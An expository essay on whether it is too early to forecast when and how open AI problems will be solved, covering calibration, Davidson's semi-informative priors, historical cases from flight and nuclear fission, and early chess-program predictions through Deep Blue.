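# Is it too early to forecast when and how open problems in AI will be solved?

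## What it means to forecast the solution of an unsolved problem

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising objects, holding a conversation or proving theorems. Much of the research concerns open problems, which are tasks or questions that nobody yet knows how to solve. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on such problems up to January 2023. Its examples include building machines that keep learning without losing what they have already learned, and systems whose goals match those of people. Since the 1950s, researchers have also forecast when such problems would be solved, what the solution would look like and which school of research would find it. They disagree about whether anyone can justify such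 a forecast before researchers understand the problem well.

The answer affects how people spend money and time. A research funder who expects larger versions of today's systems to solve a problem will pay for computers, while one who thinks a new idea is necessary will pay people to look for it. Governments must likewise decide how to prepare. In *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser recalled a conversation between the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, who both thought smarter-than-human machines were possible. Yudkowsky expected them within one to ten decades, whereas Aaronson found a few thousand years more reasonable. Work on making the machines safe is urgent if Yudkowsky is right but can wait for centuries if Aaronson is.

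Some decisions don't depend on when powerful AI arrives. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that a government gains from having staff who can evaluate AI systems whether powerful AI comes in 2030 or 2050. But strict near-term safety rules make sense only if it comes soon, and waiting to see how the labour market adjusts makes sense only if it comes much later.

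### When, how and from which school

A timing forecast states when a problem will be solved. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this prediction among the field's early failures.

A form forecast predicts the method or components of the solution. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns abstract representations of the world by observing it.

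Other forecasts concern research traditions, which are communities that share methods and assumptions. For example, researchers currently disagree about what it will take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some researchers expect deep learning, the tradition of training many-layered neural networks on data, to reach AGI with more computing power and small improvements. Others expect that neural networks will first have to incorporate methods from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, or be replaced by a new paradigm.

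A forecaster who is good at one kind of forecast may not be good at another. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI models, using 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They asked the models whether an advance would happen by a given date, which of several mechanisms would make it possible, what method they would propose, and in which month the result would appear. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism 79% of the time for advances made after its training data ended, against 25% for random guessing. But it scored only 49% on whether those advances would happen by the given date, no better than a coin toss. Of the six models tested, LLaMA 3.3 was the worst at picking mechanisms but the best at predicting dates.

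These results do not transfer directly to human experts, and the date scores may overrate a model that simply predicts near dates, since all the events fell within 27 months. The success with mechanisms is also less impressive than it looks, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method unaided, its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for matching the method that scientists actually used, although graders scored the feasibility of the models' proposals clearly higher. There are many workable ways to reach most goals, and a forecaster can know several of them without knowing which one people will use.

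### Capabilities and solutions

A capability is what a system can do, not how it does it. In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder investigating risks from advanced AI, Muehlhauser argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast over long periods than the solutions that deliver them. In his example, it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which architecture will perform it.

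His reason was that economic and other incentives act more strongly on the capability. Customers pay for cheap computation, and few care which circuits supply it. If one design reaches its limits, manufacturers have good reason to try another, and the price can continue to fall while the underlying technology changes. Something like this happened around 2004, when processors stopped getting faster at performing one step after another and the industry had to turn to chips that perform many steps in parallel. According to the figures in the MIRI essay, calculations per dollar nevertheless kept growing exponentially at least until 2010. Extrapolating the price would therefore have worked well, unlike extrapolating the speed of a single processor. It was also not obvious which hardware would matter for AI. Leech and colleagues recount that the chips that made deep networks practical to train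 came out of years of spending on graphics for entertainment.

Computing power, however, is a favourable example for forecasting because it has a unit and a market, and its best-known trend, Moore's law, became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Common sense has no such unit, and no industry roadmap sets out how much of it machines should have by a given year. A forecast of capability may also be more reliable than a forecast of the solution's form, but a funder choosing between two methods needs the latter.

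### Four conditions of understanding

Whether a problem is "well understood" is not a single yes-or-no matter. At least four conditions can hold, separately and to different degrees:

- the goal is defined;
- progress can be measured;
- the missing parts are known;
- a method is known and only needs resources.

Defining the goal of a forecast lets people check it later, but does not by itself make the forecast any better. Surveys of experts ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). One survey defines this as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is too vague to settle a bet. Muehlhauser suggested a stricter version: a machine that, in 95% of the occupations in the official US list, performs at least as well as the median paid worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing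 95% to 70%, or requiring the machine to cost no more than the worker, would make it a forecast of a different event. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) mentions a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which a reader could not check without first working out what would count as one.

AI researchers often measure progress by competing on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. They keep some of the test data hidden so that a system cannot succeed by memorising the answers. If scores rise steadily, a forecaster can extrapolate them, but a high score may not mean that the goal has been reached. Mitchell describes programs that beat the human score on benchmarks named after reading comprehension and language understanding, partly by exploiting statistical shortcuts, while remaining far from having those general abilities. A mathematical conjecture, by contrast,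 has an exactly defined goal but often no useful measure of how close a proof is.

For some problems, researchers can list what current systems lack. In 2016 such a list for HLMI might have included hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logical reasoning with statistical learning. A forecaster can then try to estimate the quickest way to develop everything on the list, which gives an earliest plausible date. Muehlhauser had seen nobody, himself included, convert such a list into years by a method much better than gut feeling. The list may also be incomplete, or a single advance may supply several items.

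When a problem can be solved by a known method that needs only resources, the timing depends on money, equipment and labour. Muehlhauser's MIRI essay gives the example of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer. Because this seems to depend mostly on scaling up existing technologies such as microscopy, it may be largely an engineering problem, and its arrival may be more predictable than that of other kinds of AI. But the essay also notes that in 2013 nobody had yet emulated even a simple worm, and much of the necessary neuroscience was missing.

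Experts can therefore disagree about whether a condition holds, and the dispute over AGI is partly of this sort. Researchers who expect scaling to suffice think the method already exists and needs more computing power and data. LeCun thinks he can name missing parts. Knowing what is missing is a weaker kind of understanding than having the method, and it supports a less exact date.

### Premature forecasts

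A forecast is premature if it is more precise than the forecaster's evidence can support, whether or not it turns out to be right. Simon's twenty-year forecast would have been premature even if a machine had met the deadline, unless he had evidence that could distinguish twenty years from forty or eighty. Similarly, a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens.

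Ignorance of the date does not rule out every statement about the date. In 2013 Muehlhauser proposed two limits in the MIRI essay: nobody should be 70% confident that AI will arrive within 30 years, and nobody should be 70% confident that it will take more than 100. If *T* is the number of years until arrival, then

P(*T* < 30) < 0.7 and P(*T* > 100) < 0.7.

A forecast that puts 30% on the first 30 years, 40% on the following 70 and 30% on everything later satisfies both limits, as do many quite different forecasts. The limits still rule out confidence that AI is imminent or that it is millennia away, and they leave enough probability on the coming decades to justify some preparation. Three years later, Muehlhauser gave his own 70% interval for HLMI as roughly 10 to 120 years and called even that estimate unstable.

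Another weakness of single dates is that people may produce them by default. Muehlhauser suspected that forecasters with no idea of the answer tend to choose something between 10 and 50 years, because a shorter time seems unreasonable without a clear path to the technology and a longer one seems overconfident. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 published timelines for human-level AI and found that predictions of 15 to 25 years were the most common. Their better-known conclusion, that experts' dates look no different from those of non-experts, rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column on how people reached their predictions for a record of who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, although Sarma and colleagues still repeat the old conclusion. In Armstrong's recount, which used very sparse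 data, 27% of AI researchers' predictions and 47% of futurists' fell 10 to 25 years ahead. Experts may well know something that others do not, but a cluster of dates in that range is weak evidence of it.

### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters often summarise a distribution by its median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100 has a median of 2045, but does not expect the event in that particular year and gives it a 10% chance of coming after 2100. A group's median, by contrast, is the middle of its members' answers, and it can hide wide disagreement.

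Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 75%, about three in four occur. The Brier score measures the error of each forecast as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose that four people forecast whether AI systems will pass benchmarks A, B, C and D within a year, and that the systems pass all but D:

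| Forecaster | Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.250 |
| Calibrated | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 0.188 |
| Overconfident | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.228 |
| Discerning | 90%, 90%, 90%, 20% | 0.018 |

The calibrated forecaster's score is (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4. The overconfident forecaster does slightly better on A, B and C, but loses more on D than they gain on the other three. The discerning forecaster does best by telling the benchmarks apart, which calibration alone does not require. Four questions are far too few to judge a forecaster.

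Calibration is hard to check for forecasts of AGI, which will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecast has yet come due for scoring, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Overconfidence can still be detected before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, examined readers' forecasts of the percentage of human competitors that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. He had asked for 90% confidence ranges, and anyone unsure could have answered 0 to 100. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them.

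### Is it worth forecasting at all?

Some researchers think it is too early to forecast human-level AI. Mitchell argues that predicted dates reflect our biases and our poor understanding of intelligence, and she warns against treating each success on a narrow task as a step along a known path. She borrows the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to the first monkey to climb a tree claiming progress towards the moon. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion about timing, using the examples of powered flight and nuclear energy. Mitchell's argument also counts against confident predictions that human-level AI is far off, because they too require knowing how much work remains.

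A second group, including Muehlhauser, accepts the ignorance and expresses it as a wide probability distribution. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reached a compatible view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In five case studies, they found that experts were generally overconfident and that all types of prediction should express more uncertainty.

Others think narrower forecasts are possible where there is a measured trend. Muehlhauser cites a large retrospective study of technology forecasts in which quantitative trend analysis usually beat expert judgement. Yet he put very little weight on extrapolating computing power to HLMI, since nobody knew how much computation it would take or when the software would follow. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction, rating trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific AGI dates as a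 poor one.

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini argues that people should forecast even if they are likely to do it badly. He complains that confident people make claims too vague to refute, such as that AI can never reason, and avoid testable ones, such as that AI will never beat a human at Go. To counter this, he wrote about 30 questions that ask for probabilities or 90% ranges, with a yearly reminder of what each person answered. The probabilities later show whether a forecaster who was wrong had been sure or merely guessing.

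The AI Futures Project has put *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, through such a test. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group could discover the direction and rough size of its error within a year only because it had written down numbers. Poor forecasts can do harm, though, since optimistic ones can attract money and talent and pessimistic ones can breed complacency. Carlini's case is therefore stronger for stating a probability that will later be scored than for putting a date in a headline.

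## Powered flight and nuclear energy

Researchers who distrust predicted dates for human-level AI often cite powered flight and nuclear energy, because people who were close to succeeding thought success was decades away or unlikely. But the quotations used as evidence have changed in retelling, and the originals support a narrower lesson.

### What Wilbur Wright predicted

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in North Carolina that they had designed using lift tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *What happened in 1901?*, the glider performed far below their predictions, needing more wind and a steeper angle than expected. One glide covered 389 feet, a record, but Wilbur considered the money and time they had spent and called the experiments a failure. *Not within a Thousand Years*, an online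 history of the glider, quotes his later account of predicting then that people would fly one day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime".

There are two other versions, and all three are recollections. *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, from Today in Science History, quotes Wilbur confessing that he told Orville man would not fly for fifty years. Orville remembered him saying a thousand. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "fifty years" is much the same forecast as "our lifetime", but a thousand years is a different one.

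On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. By October 1905, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, they had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. Whether success means the 1903 flights or the 1905 aeroplane, Wilbur's forecast date was more than four decades too late.

He made the forecast when he knew that the glider lacked lift but not why. The brothers suspected that Lilienthal's measurements were wrong, and knew that a standard coefficient in their formula might be too. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts that they felt almost ready to abandon aeronautics. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings, which gave them the numbers they lacked. He would have had much better evidence for a forecast six months later.

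Wilbur had been right that flight was possible. In a legal deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, he said that he and Orville came to believe in human flight because so many differently built animals could fly. This gave them a reason to think that a solution existed, but not a date for it.

Wilbur also said that the error had made him distrust himself ever since, but he kept forecasting. In January 1908, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he told his fellow aviation pioneer that he still expected anyone else to need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He noted with some satisfaction that two years had passed since three rivals in France predicted that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. That same January, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. Whether this proved Wilbur wrong depends on what counts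 as "independently", since French builders had studied descriptions of the Wrights' gliders. The three-month forecast was too optimistic on any reading, so forecasters of flight erred in both directions.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Very few protons hit a nucleus, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He could not have been talking about nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, as people sometimes claim, because nobody discovered it until the end of 1938. Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, but wrong to speak as if no other were possible.

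Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard filed a patent on this chain reaction in 1934. He had the mechanism five years before anyone knew which element would work, and his own experiments failed to find one. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that in December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to say there was no longer any point in maintaining it. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he withdrew the letter.

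Szilard recalls in his reminiscences that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi answered ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if one may die of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky retells this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes it sound like a blunder. But Fermi did not claim that a chain reaction was impossible when he gave it a 10% chance, and he did not name a date. Yudkowsky believes that a year later Fermi also said nuclear power was fifty years off, but he admits to having lost the source, so the claim should not be used as evidence.

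Within weeks, experiments in New York and Paris showed that splitting uranium does release extra neutrons. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's group started the first self-sustaining chain reaction at the University of Chicago. By then Fermi could forecast it almost to the hour, because the group had measured the neutrons as it stacked layers of graphite and uranium, and had calculated in advance which layer would be enough. Such an exact forecast was justified because the method was known and needed only more material.

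Szilard did warn the American government in time. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses his 1939 letter to distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Szilard could foresee nuclear weapons, they point out, but could not have predicted that the first would be ready to test in six years. That is true of the bomb, but the letter, which Albert Einstein signed, did loosely forecast when a chain reaction would be possible, saying it was almost certainly achievable in the immediate future. It took three years and four months. The letter also made a mistaken forecast about the bomb's form, that it might prove too heavy for aircraft.

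These details complicate the generalisation in MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that scientists have been far better at foreseeing whether a technology is feasible and what it will be like than at foreseeing when a breakthrough will come. The two cases fit it well on feasibility, but only roughly on what the technology would be like. Szilard foresaw the chain reaction, but not which element would sustain it or how much the bomb would weigh.

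### Yudkowsky's argument from these cases

Yudkowsky built a general argument on this history in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He was answering people who wanted to put off AGI safety work until there were clearer signs that AGI was near. The argument has four main steps.

To know that AGI is decades away, a person would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get. People tend to learn this only when the problem is nearly solved. Until then, someone who says "fifty years" is mostly reporting that they do not see how to do it. An expert is about as likely to see no way to solve the problem when the solution is two years away as when it is fifty years away, so learning that an expert sees none should hardly change anyone's view of the date.

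The date of a breakthrough depends on the best-informed group, not on the average researcher. In November 1942, Fermi knew that a chain reaction was imminent, but physicists outside the secret project did not. People who estimate how far off a breakthrough is by how difficult the problem seems to them are relying on their own knowledge, and they may know less than the best-informed group.

Tools also change. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy, so they cannot tell from its difficulty whether a solution is near. He compares them to Rutherford, whose generation had to split atoms by laboriously bombarding them.

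Finally, Yudkowsky doubts that most confident long-range forecasts come from a model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one about the Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding. He inferred that people who cannot rule out much over two years are not justified in ruling out AGI for decades. But he was asking them to identify the exact limit of what was possible, which is harder than recognizing that something is far beyond it. Someone who doesn't know the fastest possible marathon time can still be sure that a runner will not finish in an hour.

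Yudkowsky concludes that confident timing forecasts are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, and that there will be no agreed signal that AGI is coming. He compares such a signal to a fire alarm, drawing on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. An alarm lets everyone act without fear of looking foolish. He thinks advances in AI will always be like the smoke, because people can argue about what each one means.

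The strongest step in the argument is that people rarely know until late how many pieces are missing, and both historical cases support it. Wilbur did not know which of his numbers was wrong, and Szilard did not know about fission. But this step counts equally against confidence that AGI is near. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, so the argument supports a wide range of dates rather than an early one. MIRI goes further, saying it would not be surprised by smarter-than-human AI in two or five years and would be surprised if such AI were still more than twenty years away. Yudkowsky's best guess is that developers need between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This is the kind of estimate he had argued people can rarely make until late. Flight and fission do not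 support either figure, and MIRI presents both as guesses based on recent progress.

The step about the best-informed group also creates a tension. If the leading project knows most, outsiders should listen to it, but MIRI gives little weight to what the heads of AI companies predict in public, because companies can always hype their products. Although this suspicion is reasonable, it leaves outsiders with no good way to use the best information.

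### The choice of examples

Flight and fission are famous partly because success came so soon after someone had doubted it. People rarely collect the forecasts of "fifty years" that came true, or the doubts about inventions that never worked. MIRI itself mentions fusion power, which has been forecast to be "twenty years away" for fifty years. The three-month forecast from France and Simon's forecast of machines that could do all human work were also too optimistic. To learn how often experts are too pessimistic, one would need to gather all forecasts of a given kind, including those about problems that remain unsolved.

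Some of the best-known quotations are not forecasts. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wrights flew a little over two months later. The passage is a joke comparing inventors to the evolution of birds, with no estimate behind it, though Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a confident assertion. Such quotations show that people ridiculed flight, but they are not evidence of how accurate informed people's forecasts were.

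The selected cases show that a problem can be solved within three years of someone saying "I cannot see how to do it." Estimating a probability also requires knowing how often this happens, which these cases can't show.

### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for doubt in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against the belief that social science can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He argued that the course of history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. If we could anticipate today what we will only know tomorrow, we would already know it today. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that new knowledge shapes it.

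Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel's inventor will appear within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and then realises that there is nothing left to predict, because describing the wheel meant inventing it. MacIntyre concludes that no one can predict an invention that consists essentially of a radically new concept.

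This is a good argument against forecasting a solution's form in full, because a forecaster who could state every detail of an AGI design would have solved the problem. But it doesn't rule out coarser forecasts. In 1799 George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion. Someone who had seen that sketch could have predicted the broad type of the Wrights' machine a century early without knowing the right shape for its wings.

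Another limit is that when a discovery depends on a fact about nature, someone can state that fact in advance as a hypothesis and give it a probability. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that a heavy nucleus struck by neutrons might break into several large pieces. Few took the idea seriously, and experiments confirmed it only four years later. Describing the wheel may amount to inventing it, but Noddack described fission without establishing that it happens.

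Popper's argument has even less force against forecasts of timing. A forecaster can give mathematicians a 25% chance of proving a conjecture within fifty years without knowing any of the proof, and only needs some evidence about how long similar conjectures have lasted. Popper allowed that some social predictions are possible. His argument does explain why forecasts of timing have to be rough. Forecasters who don't know what the missing discovery is can't add up the remaining steps, so they must rely on trends or on the history of comparable problems.

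### Turning ignorance into a probability

John McCarthy, who helped found AI research in the 1950s, expressed his uncertainty as a range. Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study of past AI forecasts, found the remark no earlier than a 1977 article. The article quoted McCarthy as saying that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article gave the same range for domestic robots, and by 1981 Marvin Minsky was quoting it as four to 400. Muehlhauser suspected that McCarthy had been as optimistic as his colleagues in the field's early years.

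The range reflects real uncertainty but gives little information without probabilities. If success were equally likely in every year between five and 500, the chance of it within fifty years would be 9%. If success were equally likely in each doubling of the wait, that chance would be 50%. A government would prepare differently in the two cases.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to derive such probabilities from very little information. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that there was still no AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

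He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is initially equally likely, then after *n* failures the probability of success in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI in the following 16 years. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of a year as the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%.

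Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/*N*. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of failing that year is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), the chance of failing the year after is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied over *m* years, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

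P(success within *m* more years) = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *N* = 300, *n* = 70 and *m* = 20, this is 20/389, or about 5%. Seventy years of failure reduce the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected the problem to take centuries should not be surprised that it is still unsolved after seventy years. Davidson points out that this model gives a very low probability of AGI only if one assumes at the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

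The formula gives these chances of success in the twenty years from 2026, for different values of *N* and different dates for the start of serious research:

| First-year chance | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 21% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 11% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 5.8% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| 1/1000 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

Davidson considered starting in 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then, and in 1650 because philosophers were starting to represent reasoning with symbols. The starting year makes a large difference only when the first-year chance is high or the start is very early. The choice of *N* matters more. He favoured values from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his best guess, after comparing AGI with several other classes of events, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was explicitly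 trying to build. His 11 successful examples of such technologies took a median of 75 years, but he adjusted for the fact that looking only at successes makes these projects seem easier than they are. He called all these arguments fairly weak. Using the growth of research effort or computing power instead of calendar years raised the estimates. His overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with plausible choices giving 1% to 18%.

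Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) likewise stresses how heavily the result depends on the choice of comparison. A commenter on the explainer went further and called the method useless, because research has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could judge. Davidson can partly answer this, because a forecaster may start from a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, and work back to *N* = 300. The result then no longer depends on whether a trial lasts a month or a year, though it still depends on the 25% estimate.

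A more serious limitation is that the person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, and says that for some people it is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. Given the progress since then, the omission could now make them too low. The 5% is therefore a starting point, and someone who reported it as their forecast for 2046 would be ignoring most of what is known.

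Flight shows how much such an omission can matter. Someone in 1901 who counted 102 years of failure since Cayley's sketch and took *N* = 100 would have calculated a 1% chance of powered flight within two years and a 20% chance within fifty. Those odds would have been a good reason not to rule out flight for fifty years, which Wilbur did, but they wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the flight of 1903. A forecaster needed to know about the gliders and the wind tunnel to do that.

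### Why the expected wait need not shrink

A forecast of "fifty years" made shortly before a breakthrough may not have been a bad forecast. Someone who rolls an ordinary die until a six comes up should expect to need six rolls on average. After ten failures, they should still expect to need six more, because the earlier rolls don't affect the next one. The same estimate is correct immediately before the successful roll, even though only one roll remains.

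A problem's hazard rate is the chance that it is solved in the next year, given that it is still unsolved. For the die, the corresponding chance is always one in six. If powered flight had had a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, then in every year until it happened, a perfectly informed forecaster would have expected an average wait of another fifty years. But the same forecaster would have given it a 64% chance of happening within fifty years and a 4% chance within two. Wilbur's mistake in saying that man would not fly for fifty years was that he all but ruled out earlier dates, even though fifty years could have been the correct average wait.

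Similarly, experts who always put fusion twenty years away may be consistent, because a constant 5% chance of success each year always gives an expected wait of twenty years. But at that rate, fifty years of failure would have a probability of only about 8%, so the long delay is some evidence that the true rate is lower.

In Davidson's model, the forecaster does not know how many sides the die has, and each failure makes a higher number more likely. The median wait therefore grows by a year with each year of failure. With *N* = 300, it is 299 years at the start and 369 years after seventy failures.

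Neither version describes a research project that is visibly getting closer to its goal. Fermi's hazard rate was low in 1939 and close to certainty on the last day, because his group could measure what was still missing. Between 2021 and 2023, the community forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI moved from 2049 to 2033, cutting the remaining wait from 28 years to ten. The passing of two years cannot justify that change by itself. The forecasters needed evidence that the hazard rate was rising, such as a measured trend or the arrival of a missing part.

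## Chess, Go and the Winograd schemas

Many AI researchers once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to win at chess, to win at Go, or to work out what "they" refers to in a sentence. Machines have now done all three, so we can check when people expected each success, how they thought a machine would achieve it, and what they believed it would prove.

### Simon's ten years

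On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech, written with Allen Newell, to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It also predicted that, in the same period, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

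They had little evidence for the date. In passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. One program could prove mathematical theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play basic chess. No chess program had played in a human tournament, so nobody could measure how fast such programs were improving.

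Simon and Newell expected computers to solve problems as people do, with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking out the few options worth considering. They tried this in the chess program they wrote with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the program was meant to imitate the play of grandmasters, and it took more than an hour for each move.

The first AI researchers also chose chess because of a belief about intelligence. According to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, they thought a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. They believed they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other problems. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that somebody might have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

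In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. This was almost forty years after Simon's speech, in which he had predicted it would happen within ten. In emails the following year (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. That is a fair defence of his claim that computers would one day play championship chess, which many people doubted in 1957, but not of his ten-year deadline.

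### How Deep Blue chose its moves

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of positions, in which each legal move or reply leads to a new position. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead one move for each side means examining about 1,200 positions, and two moves for each side about 1.5 million. No computer can follow every line to the end of the game, since there are around 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. The program therefore stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. A very simple one adds up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9.

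The program then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose that move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program, while move B allows replies worth +1 and 0. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5 and B with the reply worth 0, so the program should play B, even though A could lead to the best position of the four. If the program examines B first, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply worth −5, because A is then already worse than B. At best, this shortcut reduces the number of positions it must examine to roughly the square root, so it can search about twice as deep in the same time.

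Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, using 480 chips designed for chess. Its evaluation function used some 8,000 features of a position, which its engineers had chosen and weighted with advice from grandmasters. Simon and Newell had expected almost the opposite method, in which a program would pick out only a few positions to examine.

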